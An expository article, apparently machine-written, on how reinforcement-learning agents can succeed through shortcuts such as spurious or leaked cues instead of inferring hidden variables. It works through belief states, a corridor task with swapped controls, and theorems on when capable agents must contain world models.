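# How trained agents succeed without inferring the hidden variable: shortcuts on the training distribution

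## Hidden variables and the agents that may or may not infer them

A hidden variable, also called a latent variable, is a feature of a situation that affects which action or answer is right but that an agent cannot observe directly. Examples include an opponent's cards in poker and the illness behind a patient's symptoms. An agent here is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program. Most agents now get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them until they score well on a large collection of practice situations. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such agents, the score is a sum of numerical rewards.

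A trained agent can do well at a task with a hidden variable either by inferring the variable or by learning an easier method that earns the same score in the training situations. Telling these cases apart requires terms for what an agent sees, what it remembers and what it would need to know.

### Acting on partial observations

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of such tasks in artificial intelligence, adapted from operations research. Its opening example is a robot navigating a large office building. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner, and many junctions look alike, so its location is often uncertain.

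A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that does not see the state of the world. At each step the world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o) and collects a reward R(s, a). It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

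The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its memory is whatever it keeps of that history and uses to choose actions. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) write memory as a function that condenses a history of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. An agent without memory chooses its action from the latest observation alone, so in the office building it would do the same thing at every junction that looks the same.

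### The belief state

A robot that wants to use its history well can keep a belief state: a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything observed and done so far. After each step it updates the old belief b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O shifts probability toward the states that make the actual observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

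Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three plain cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities are now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it tries east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell, just east of the goal, rises to 0.736. The agent now has good reason to go west, even though the plain cells all look the same to it.

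The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the agent has it, more detail about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state, and so would not raise the agent's expected reward. An agent that computes its beliefs correctly and picks the best action for each belief therefore behaves optimally.

This result shows that a belief state is enough for optimal behaviour. It leaves open whether an optimal agent must have one inside it, and the same paper contains an example where it need not. In the tiger problem, an agent stands before two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door earns −100. The agent can also listen, which earns −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The best policy is to keep listening until one side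 has had two more growls than the other, then open the door with fewer growls. After one extra growl on the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5. A second extra growl raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7. An agent can carry out this policy with a small counter, without representing a probability.

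Keeping the counter is still a form of inference. Its value rises and falls with the sounds the tiger makes, and in this problem the difference between the two counts determines the belief exactly. The example shows only that an explicit probability distribution is unnecessary.

Adaptive controllers in engineering are a looser example. They tune themselves while running a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them are guaranteed to make the machine follow its target even when the data they gather would be too poor to identify its parameters. They learn as much as the control objective requires. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that the classical theorems show optimal control can use belief states, but don't show that it must. Several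 newer theorems, including Nayebi's, do derive such requirements for agents that perform well over a specified range of situations.

### The corridor task

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, built a task in which the hidden variable is whether the agent's up and down controls are swapped. They are swapped in half the episodes (runs of the task), so that pressing "up" moves the agent down and pressing "down" moves it up. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where one arm leads up and the other down, and an instruction names the end it must reach. Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong end or running out of time gives 0, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent sees its own position and the instruction, but neither indicates whether the controls are swapped.

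The corridor gives no hint either, since only vertical moves reveal the setting. The agent's belief at the fork is therefore still fifty-fifty, and the two settings call for opposite buttons. An agent that simply commits to an arm succeeds in half its episodes. If the arms are longer than one step, it can raise its success rate to 100 per cent by pressing "up" once and remembering what happened. In half the episodes, the press takes it the wrong way and it has to step back, which adds two moves, so the average penalty for the extra moves is 0.01 per episode.

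Yamin and colleagues trained several agents on the task for 5,000 episodes each. A network without memory succeeded 19 per cent of the time, well below the rate it would have achieved by picking a branch blindly and sticking to it. Training had given it contradictory feedback at the fork, so it wavered there or went back down the corridor until time ran out. A network that received its last few positions and actions succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75 to 78 per cent.

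A simple classifier was also fitted to each network's internal activity at the fork, to test whether the control setting could be read from it. On the first visit the classifier was at chance for every agent, because the agent had no evidence about the setting yet. On later visits, after the agent had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for the agents with memory and 50 per cent for the one without. The setting appears in memory when the agent gets evidence for it, which is about as clear a sign of inference as a trained network is likely to give.

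### Three ways to the same score

Small changes to the training episodes make the trial step unnecessary.

Suppose the corridor walls are blue whenever the controls work normally and red whenever they are swapped, perhaps because the designer made two versions of the level and decorated them differently. An agent can learn one rule for each combination of colour and instruction (blue and "up", press up; red and "up", press down; and so on) and reach the correct end every time. It needs no memory, and it earns about 0.01 more per episode than an agent that tests the controls, because it never has to step back. But the paint has no effect on the controls, so the same rules succeed half the time if the walls are repainted at random and fail every time if the two colours are exchanged.

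Or suppose a leftover debugging display prints the control setting in a corner of the agent's image. Four rules suffice here too. Yamin and colleagues tested a similar case as a benchmark. A memoryless network that received the setting as an extra input succeeded in every evaluation episode, outperforming all the agents that had to infer it. The margin probably overstates how hard the inference is, since a recurrent network with the same extra input succeeded in only 78 per cent of episodes. Repainting the level would not affect the printed setting, because the display reads it from the controls. An agent that relies on the display could therefore keep succeeding through many changes of scenery, but would have to guess if the display were removed.

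Finally, suppose the controls never swap during training. An agent that always presses the button named in the instruction then gets a perfect score, because there is nothing to infer. When swapped episodes return and make up half of the total, the agent fails in all of them and succeeds in the rest.

### Inference, cues and shortcuts

An agent's training distribution is the set of situations it trains on and how often each one occurs. All four versions of the corridor task have the same layout, buttons and rewards. They differ in which situations occur and what the agent can see in them.

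A cue is an observable feature that, on the training distribution, indicates the hidden variable or the right answer. Wall colour is a spurious correlate, a cue that is connected with the controls only because of how the designer built the levels. The printed setting is a leaked cue, which puts the answer in the input through a channel the designer did not intend.

Inferring the hidden variable means forming an internal state from evidence that the variable itself produces, so that the state keeps tracking the variable when incidental cues change. The result of a trial step is such evidence, because the control setting determines it whatever colour the walls are. A shortcut is a policy or predictor that does well on the training distribution without inferring the intended hidden variable. The two differ in where the information comes from, so internal activity alone does not show which one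 an agent has. A network that reads wall colour also encodes the control setting, in a sense, and a classifier like the one above could probably extract it on the first visit to the fork.

The word "intended" matters too. If the designer had put the display there as part of the interface, reading it would be the right way to do the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that gathered many scattered failures under this name, concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Their own definition is behavioural: a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under more challenging conditions. They pass on a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was odd, given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The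 rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared. (The source is a personal communication from some time in the early 1990s, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of shortcut learning, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) gives a convenient one for agents, based on robots that act on camera images and a written instruction. The instructed task is T, the visual information needed to carry it out is U, an irrelevant visual cue is Z, and the action is A. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent. The intended policy chooses A from U and T, and the shortcut policy chooses A from U and Z. The two policies can behave alike as long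 as tasks and cues are paired as they were in training, so the test is to change the pairings and see whether the robot follows the task or the cue. In the corridor example, T is the control setting and Z is the wall colour.

The substitution is not quite exact, because the robot's instruction is in plain view. Some robots still follow the camera angle instead of the instruction. But one of the models that Gerigk and colleagues trained on the same demonstrations showed no shortcut behaviour, and replacing the pretrained network at its core generally made it worse. A training distribution can make a shortcut available, but the policy a network learns also depends on the network itself.

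### What a score can show

In the original corridor task, good performance is good evidence that an agent has inferred the hidden variable. Only the results of vertical moves reveal the control setting, so an agent that succeeds much more than half the time must be responding to those results. In the variants, an agent can score perfectly without ever testing the controls. Fresh episodes from the training distribution would not expose the shortcut, because it works on those as well. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy image classifier trained to tell stars from moons. Shape, the number of white pixels and position in the image would each separate the two classes, both in the training pictures and in new pictures made the same way. The network had learned position, which became clear only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

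Scores can mislead even where no cue is present. Tao and colleagues found that, on several popular benchmarks that hide part of a simulated robot's state, recurrent networks with the partial view often beat memoryless networks with the full view. Recovering the hidden part cannot explain this advantage, because the memoryless networks already had it. One possible reason, suggested in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), is that adding memory to a network can also add parameters, and a larger network may represent a better policy. Both papers recommend comparing scores with and without the hidden information while holding everything else fixed.

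A more exact question is whether any policy that does not infer the variable could have reached a given score on a given set of situations. In the corridor, the answer depends on whether the controls ever swap and, if they do, on how reliably anything else in view correlates with the swap.

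## What the necessity theorems prove, and over which situations

Several theorems support the idea that a capable agent must contain a model of its environment. Each makes a necessity claim, meaning that any agent that performs well enough must represent a given thing internally. The theorems apply only to agents that do well over a particular set of situations or goals, and the smaller that set is, the less the agent has to represent.

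Most of the theorems measure performance by regret, how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, either on average or in the worst case over a stated set of situations. Their proofs share the argument that if two situations require different actions, an agent that does well in both must respond to something that differs between them. The theorems differ in which situations they cover and in how much an observer can reconstruct from the agent's responses.

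### The Good Regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and together they produce an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

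Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state, r = h(s). They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states mapped through h.

To prove the theorem, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcome distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them with no loss. Conant and Ashby admit that regulators that mix equivalent actions are just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

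This result is much weaker than the title implies. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator can ignore the system altogether and still qualify as a model of it, because a function can assign the same action to every state. For example, an agent in the corridor task that stands still until time runs out fails in every episode, so if the possible outcomes are success and failure, their entropy is zero. Its action is also a constant function of the control setting. By the 1970 definitions, this agent is therefore a good regulator and a model of the controls.

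Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. He objects, among other things, that the proof gives the regulator the system's state as input, which leaves no hidden variable to infer and lets a regulator that merely copies its input to its output count as a model. A later forum post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance but doesn't address the problem of trivial models.

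Research on artificial life has also produced many systems that perform a task without an apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take these examples to suggest that the theorem does not easily generalize. They keep the link between regulation and modelling by locating the model in an observer's interpretation of the agent. This may be a useful way to describe a regulator, but it does not constrain the agent's internal state.

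### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth gets a stronger conclusion by delaying the regulator's choice of action. The regulator first receives information X about the system and must choose what to keep of it, M. It then receives further information Y, which determines which of several games it is playing, and it chooses its action from M and Y alone.

He assumes that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best play differs in at least one game. He also assumes that M stores as little information as optimal play allows. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the belief state, meaning that two values of X produce the same M exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the system's state.

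If two values of X imply the same probabilities, every game is the same problem after either of them, so a minimal memory does not separate them. If they imply different probabilities, the best play differs in some game, and an agent whose memory merged them would play that game wrong after at least one of them.

A variant of the tiger problem shows how much the variety of games matters. The agent hears exactly five growls, each on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, and then learns the penalty for opening the tiger's door. It can open that door, open the other, which is still worth 10, or open neither and get nothing. Either side can lead by one, three or five growls, so there are six possible results, each leading to a different belief.

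If the penalty is always 100, a lead of one growl is too weak to act on, while leads of three and five both justify opening a door. The agent therefore has to remember only "left", "right" or "unclear". Now suppose the penalty can be 20, 100 or 10,000. The agent needs a lead of at least one growl to open a door at a penalty of 20, three at 100 and five at 10,000. Although the growls carry the same information as before, an agent that may face any of these penalties has to remember which of the six results it got.

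The theorem assumes that the network stores as little as possible, which training does not usually enforce. Without that assumption, M could contain more than the belief state but still not less, so the part of the theorem that matters here still holds. The requirement of optimal play is more restrictive, and the later theorems relax it.

### Doing well after interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, such a network predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to change a variable.

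The agent makes a single decision based on partial observations, and it has to do well after any local intervention. A local intervention replaces a variable's value using a rule that depends on no other variable, such as fixing a patient's blood pressure at a certain level or moving every object in an image ten pixels to the left. The agent must also do well under mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with stated probabilities. It knows which intervention or mixture is in force. This makes its task easier than if it had to detect the change itself, so any knowledge it needs here is also necessary for the harder task.

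Richens and Everitt prove that optimal policies for all these cases determine the whole causal network among the variables that influence the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent has a small regret δ in each case, an observer can still recover an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal network is enough to find good policies after interventions.

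A made-up medical case illustrates the proof. Suppose a drug is worth +1 to a patient who is ill and −1 to one who is healthy, and a proportion θ of patients are ill. An optimal doctor is told that each patient has been left alone with probability q and otherwise cured in advance. The chance of illness is now qθ, so the doctor prescribes the drug whenever qθ is above one half. If an observer tries many values of q and the recommendation flips at q = 0.625, the observer can conclude that θ = 0.8. If θ were below one half, the observer would mix in an intervention that makes people ill. Richens and Everitt's procedure searches for such flips across many mixtures of interventions and uses them to solve for the network's parameters.

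The method needs the doctor's recommendation to change somewhere, so the theorem assumes domain dependence, which means that at least two possible distributions over the environment have different best policies. If a tonic did every patient the same amount of good, whatever their illness, prescribing it would be the best policy in every ward and after every intervention, and a doctor could have a perfect record without knowing anything about disease. Domain dependence rules out tasks like this. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

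The set of interventions is very large because it covers every environment variable and all mixtures of interventions. With no interventions, an agent predicting a label from features needs only the statistical relation between them, which doesn't generally reveal which causes which. In the corridor with painted walls, an agent that never faces repainted walls can treat the colour as if it set the controls. Randomly repainting the walls is a local intervention on colour, so the full set includes it, and an agent that relied on colour would do much worse over that set. For sets in between, Richens and Everitt expect robust agents to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full network, and their theorems don't determine how much.

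The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds when the agent makes a diagnosis, but not when it moves along a corridor. Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

### Doing well at many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to complete. The agent follows a deterministic policy. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

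From the policy of such an agent, an observer can construct an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. At the larger depth, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives an error of at most 0.022. The bound is less helpful for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so such an agent may have learned nothing about whether the transition ever happens.

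The proof recovers a probability from the agent's choices, using goals that can be met in two incompatible ways. For example, a gate might open 70 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it. Before pushing it 100 times, the agent must commit to either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", and it succeeds if it is right. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so as k rises from 0 to 100 its choice switches near 70. An observer can estimate the probability from where the choice switches, without watching the agent push the gate. The proof uses only a small family of such goals, so competence at every goal of depth n is more than the theorem needs.

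The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the agent's next transition must satisfy. Even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its policy does not narrow down any individual transition probability. The proof constructs a policy that remains optimal whatever value between 0 and 1 the probability takes. If an agent prefers one lever to another, the first may be at least as likely to work, but both could work nearly always or almost never.

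The theorem's worst-case condition is hard to meet in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In small environments, low average regret seems to be enough for accurate recovery.

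A more basic restriction for this question is that the agent sees the full state of the environment. It must learn how the environment changes, but it does not have to infer anything hidden about the current situation. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an equally flexible agent would need to learn about latent variables in an environment it could only partly see.

### Recovering a model and using one

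Suppose someone computes the best action for every state and goal in a small environment and writes the answers into an enormous table. An agent that looks up its actions in the table never predicts anything or plans ahead, yet it satisfies Richens and colleagues' conditions, and an observer can extract the transition probabilities from it.

Richens and colleagues accept the point. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, which leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They do defend using behaviour as evidence. Researchers usually look for world models inside neural networks by finding a map from the network's internal activity to features of the environment. Richens and colleagues also use a map, but theirs starts from the policy. Since the activity determines the policy, any information that can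 be recovered from the policy must also be present in the activity. Their method also has the advantage that one algorithm works for every agent that meets the conditions, without fitting a new classifier each time.

This is a good answer to someone who doubts that the information is there, but it does not rule out a lookup table, which also contains the information. To show that an agent uses a model, a researcher would have to alter the internal representation and see whether behaviour changes to match.

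*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the recovery result to agents that act partly at random, though an observer gets a less accurate estimate from them, and to agents with less general abilities than the original theorem assumed. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent over the full set of reachable goals, its policy would also count as competent under a different set of transition probabilities. An observer therefore cannot recover the individual true probabilities from the policy. General agents are typically near-optimal only at the transitions that matter most for their decisions, such as bottlenecks, and the paper's positive guarantees apply to those transitions.

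### Betting on what comes next

Nayebi does allow hidden state, and replaces worst-case regret with average regret. After a history h, the agent faces a test, which consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. Before the sequence begins, the agent bets on whether the event will occur.

Let p be the true probability of the event given h, and let m = |p − ½| be the margin, or how far the test is from a coin flip. The best bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the other bet wins with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it loses 2mw on average. As a fraction of the best result, its regret is

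δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

On tests with a margin of at least γ, regret is therefore at least w · c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). So an agent with low average regret can only rarely bet wrong on tests whose outcome is fairly predictable.

The consequence for memory concerns aliasing, which means treating two histories as the same in memory although they call for different actions. Take two histories h and h′ that end in the same observation, and a test whose event has probability at least ½ + γ after h and at most ½ − γ after h′. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets on the event with the same probability b in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − b after h and with probability b after h′. These add up to 1 whatever b is, so its average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2. If a randomly drawn pair of histories and test has this form, with the two histories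 aliased, with probability q, then

average regret over pairs ≥ q · c(γ)/2

At γ = 0.4, the event is at least 90 per cent likely after one history and at most 10 per cent likely after the other, and c(γ) is about 0.89. If q is 0.5, aliasing forces an average regret of at least 0.22, which would be obvious in any evaluation. If q is 0.01, the minimum is 0.0044, so an agent could ignore the distinction and still score within half a per cent of the best possible result.

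The corridor task shows how tight this bound is. Suppose that the controls are swapped in one episode in a hundred, and that the agent has already tried a vertical move and returned to the fork. The test is whether pressing "up" will take it upward. This is certain in one setting and impossible in the other, so c(γ) approaches 1. Two independently chosen episodes have different settings about 2 per cent of the time, so the bound gives a minimum regret of just under 0.01. An agent that always assumes normal controls has an average regret of exactly 0.01.

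Nayebi also needs the evaluation's fairly predictable tests to include both likely and unlikely events. Otherwise an agent could always make the same bet, as the constant regulator does. A corollary shows that an agent's memory must distinguish hidden regimes, such as the corridor's two control settings, if a change of regime reverses a confident bet often enough. But Nayebi describes necessity as "task-relative", meaning that a theorem of this type cannot show that an agent must separate states its goals never test.

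An observer also learns little from bets at even odds, because each bet shows only whether p is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that the same bet can be optimal in two environments on every test even though the probabilities behind the bets differ. To recover p, the observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. Varying it serves the same purpose as varying the penalties in the tiger example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15.

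### Two settings that share a fork

Yamin and colleagues prove a theorem designed for their corridor task. A "domain" is a hidden condition that stays fixed throughout an episode and may change how actions work. The agent chooses its actions from its memory and the current goal, and it must be near-optimal for every goal in every domain.

The theorem places two conditions on a pair of domains. First, every near-optimal policy in either domain must pass through the same observed state, called the bottleneck, with probability at least ρ. Second, the two domains' sets of good actions at the bottleneck must not overlap, and in each domain every good action must beat every action outside that domain's set by at least g. If a single action there is nearly best in both domains, the second condition fails and the agent does not need to tell the domains apart, however different they are in other ways.

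The proof compares the agent with a copy that takes a good action at the bottleneck whenever the agent would take a bad one. If the agent takes a bad action there with probability x, the copy's expected score is higher by at least ρ·dᵗ·g·x, where d is the discount factor for later rewards and t is the time of arrival. The agent is within ε of the optimum, so the copy can gain at most ε, and x is at most η = ε/(ρ·dᵗ·g). The agent therefore takes good actions with probability at least 1 − η in one domain and 1 − η′ in the other, where η′ is the same bound calculated for that domain. Since the two domains' good actions don't overlap and the agent's choice depends only on memory and goal, its memory must differ between the domains. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap, is at least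 1 − η − η′. If η and η′ are both 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8.

The corridor meets both conditions at the fork, but no agent that starts out ignorant of the controls can meet the theorem's near-optimality requirement in this task. The theorem compares an agent's score in each domain with the best score achievable in that domain, and the best policy for normal controls goes straight into the correct arm. When an agent first reaches the fork, it has no evidence about the controls, so its memory has the same distribution in both domains. The theorem itself then implies that the agent is not near-optimal. Later visits don't help, because the best policies for each domain never return to the fork, so it is no longer a bottleneck at those times. The theorem is still correct, but applying it would require a version of the corridor in which the agent could get evidence about the controls before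 the fork with little or no loss of score.

The experiments are therefore better read as evidence of what particular networks learned than as a test of the bound. Yamin and colleagues trained six types of network, eight times each. They classified the control setting from a network's activity at the fork, and also trained a small decoder to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action. The table compares the decoder's error rate at the fork with the error rate from always guessing the most common next position.

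| Network | Success rate | Setting read correctly on later visits | Decoder error at fork | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Recent positions and actions | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, positions only | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, setting supplied | 100% | not reported | 0% | 50% |
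| Recurrent, setting supplied | 78% | not reported | 0% | 52% |

With eight runs per network, the success rates have standard errors of up to 12 percentage points, so the ranking of the three networks with memory is unreliable.

Yamin and colleagues' theorem would at most predict that the memoryless network falls short of near-optimal performance, although they say it predicts the network's failure. The network did worse than a blind guess because of the contradictory feedback in training, so its score reflects the learning algorithm as well as the information it lacked.

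A second theorem in the paper concerns the decoder. If an agent's memory can predict the value of every action for a range of one-step goals, it also determines the next-state probabilities, to within twice the combined error in those predictions and in how well the goals cover the possible next states. This assumption is strong, because knowing the value of every one-step goal is already close to knowing the next-state probabilities. The results in the table are only loosely related to performance. Of the three networks with memory that had to find out the setting, the one that received recent positions and actions succeeded most often, yet its activity gave the smallest improvement over guessing.

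### A necessary distinction and a necessary inference

An agent infers a hidden variable, in the sense used here, only if it has an internal state that comes from evidence the variable itself produces. The theorems about memory imply only that an agent's memory must differ between two situations, not that such evidence caused the difference.

Suppose the designer hangs a panel halfway along the corridor, blue when the controls are normal and red when they are swapped, and the agent can see the panel only from the cell beside it. The fork looks the same in both settings. An agent that remembers the colour can go straight to the correct end every time, so it is optimal in both domains, which was impossible without the panel. Its memory at the fork separates the two domains completely, as Yamin and colleagues' theorem requires. But the agent has never tested the controls, and if someone reversed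 the panel colours, it would fail whenever it followed the remembered colour.

Nayebi's bound applies to this agent in the same way. The agent's memory never merges a history with normal controls and one with swapped controls, so there is no aliasing and no regret to explain. Even Wentworth's stronger conclusion, that memory must match the belief state, doesn't rule out using the panel. If blue has always gone with normal controls, the correct probability of normal controls after seeing blue is 1, and an agent that calculates its beliefs perfectly will use the colour too. The belief state depends on the distribution of situations, so a spurious correlate in that distribution is legitimate evidence there.

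The condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem is harder to meet, because it covers situations in which someone has changed the panel. An agent that still followed the colour after random repainting would have high regret. The condition excludes such an agent only because it covers repainted panels, and an agent trained only in the designer's original corridor has never had to do well on them.

An agent that has to tell situations apart must infer the hidden variable when those situations differ only in the evidence that variable produces. The original corridor meets this condition, since only vertical moves reveal the setting. Adding the panel breaks the condition, because the observations in the two settings already differ once the agent has walked past it.

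## When a cue is good enough: the condition on the training distribution

The coloured panel lets an agent skip an inference without losing any reward, because the colour identifies the right button in the training episodes. Whether a cue is good enough to replace the inference depends on how often each combination of cue and hidden variable occurs in training, and information theory gives an exact condition for this.

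### The exact condition

Let Z be the hidden variable. (Gerigk and colleagues use the same letter for the irrelevant cue.) Let C be the cue, together with whatever else the agent can see, such as its position and the instruction. Let A* be the best action for an agent that knows both Z and C. A shortcut that relies on C costs nothing if, on the training distribution,

I(A*; Z | C) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning the hidden variable Z would reduce uncertainty about the best action when the cue C is already known, averaged over the training situations. When it is zero, the best action is independent of Z given C.

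This amounts to saying that a perfect rule exists. By definition, I(A*; Z | C) = H(A* | C) − H(A* | C, Z), where each H is the entropy that remains once the variables after the bar are known. The second term is zero, because Z and C together determine A*. The condition therefore holds exactly when H(A* | C) is zero too, so that each value of C goes with a single best action throughout training. An agent that follows this rule does as well as one that somebody has told the value of Z, and an agent that has to discover Z for itself cannot do better than that. (If several actions tie for best, the condition only has to hold for one way of choosing among them.)

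A cue can be good enough without revealing the hidden variable. Suppose a rash always means one of two infections, and the same drug cures both. A doctor who prescribes the drug on seeing the rash is right every time without knowing which infection the patient has. The condition can even hold without any cue, as with the tonic that helps every patient equally.

Most cues are imperfect. Suppose an agent picks, for each value of C, the action that is most often best there, and is wrong with probability e. If a wrong action never costs more than L, the shortcut costs at most L·e on average, compared with knowing Z. A standard inequality also limits e to half the conditional information, measured in bits:

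e ≤ ½ · I(A*; Z | C)

The shortcut therefore adds little loss on average if the cue leaves out little information and no single mistake causes a very large loss. If the agent makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, the average loss per decision is 0.1 when each mistake causes a loss of 100, but 10 when each causes a loss of 10,000.

### What inference is worth in the corridor

In the corridor task, suppose the walls are usually blue when the controls work normally and usually red when they are swapped, and the colour matches the setting with probability r. Each setting still occurs in half the episodes. The comparison below leaves out the penalty for walking to the goal, which every policy incurs, and the penalty for running out of time.

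An agent that follows the colour and never reconsiders succeeds only when the colour is right, so it earns r on average. An agent that ignores the colour and tests the controls always succeeds but loses an average of 0.01 to wasted moves, so it earns 0.99. A better policy chooses its first press by the colour and reverses the buttons if that press takes it the wrong way. It wastes two moves only when the colour is wrong, so it earns 1 − 0.02(1 − r) on average.

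| Match between colour and controls (r) | Follow the colour | Ignore the colour and test | Follow the colour and correct | Gain from learning to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.0196 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99998 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 0.98(1 − r), which falls to zero as the match becomes perfect. At r = 0.98, an agent that follows the colour can gain only about 0.02 by learning to correct its mistakes. To correct one, it has to notice that it moved the wrong way, remember this on the way back and reverse the buttons at the fork. Without memory, it would repeat the same press at the fork until time ran out.

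Above r = 0.99, an agent earns more reward by following the colour without testing than by testing and ignoring the colour, even though the test works whatever the paint.

The training signal also becomes rarer as r rises. Correction earns a reward only in episodes where the colour is wrong. In 5,000 episodes, the number Yamin and colleagues used, the colour is wrong in about 100 at r = 0.98 and about five at r = 0.999. Nayebi's bound on aliasing also weakens, because the regret it guarantees is proportional to how often the confused situations occur.

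For any r between 0.5 and 1, the best of these policies both reads the colour and infers the control setting. Inference therefore adds reward unless the match is perfect, but a good cue can make that extra reward too small or too rare for training to produce inference.

### Three ways the condition arises

A training distribution can meet the condition, exactly or nearly, either because of how it links the cue to the hidden variable or because the hidden variable barely varies.

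The designer chose the wall colour and the control setting together, whereas the debugging display takes its text from the setting itself.

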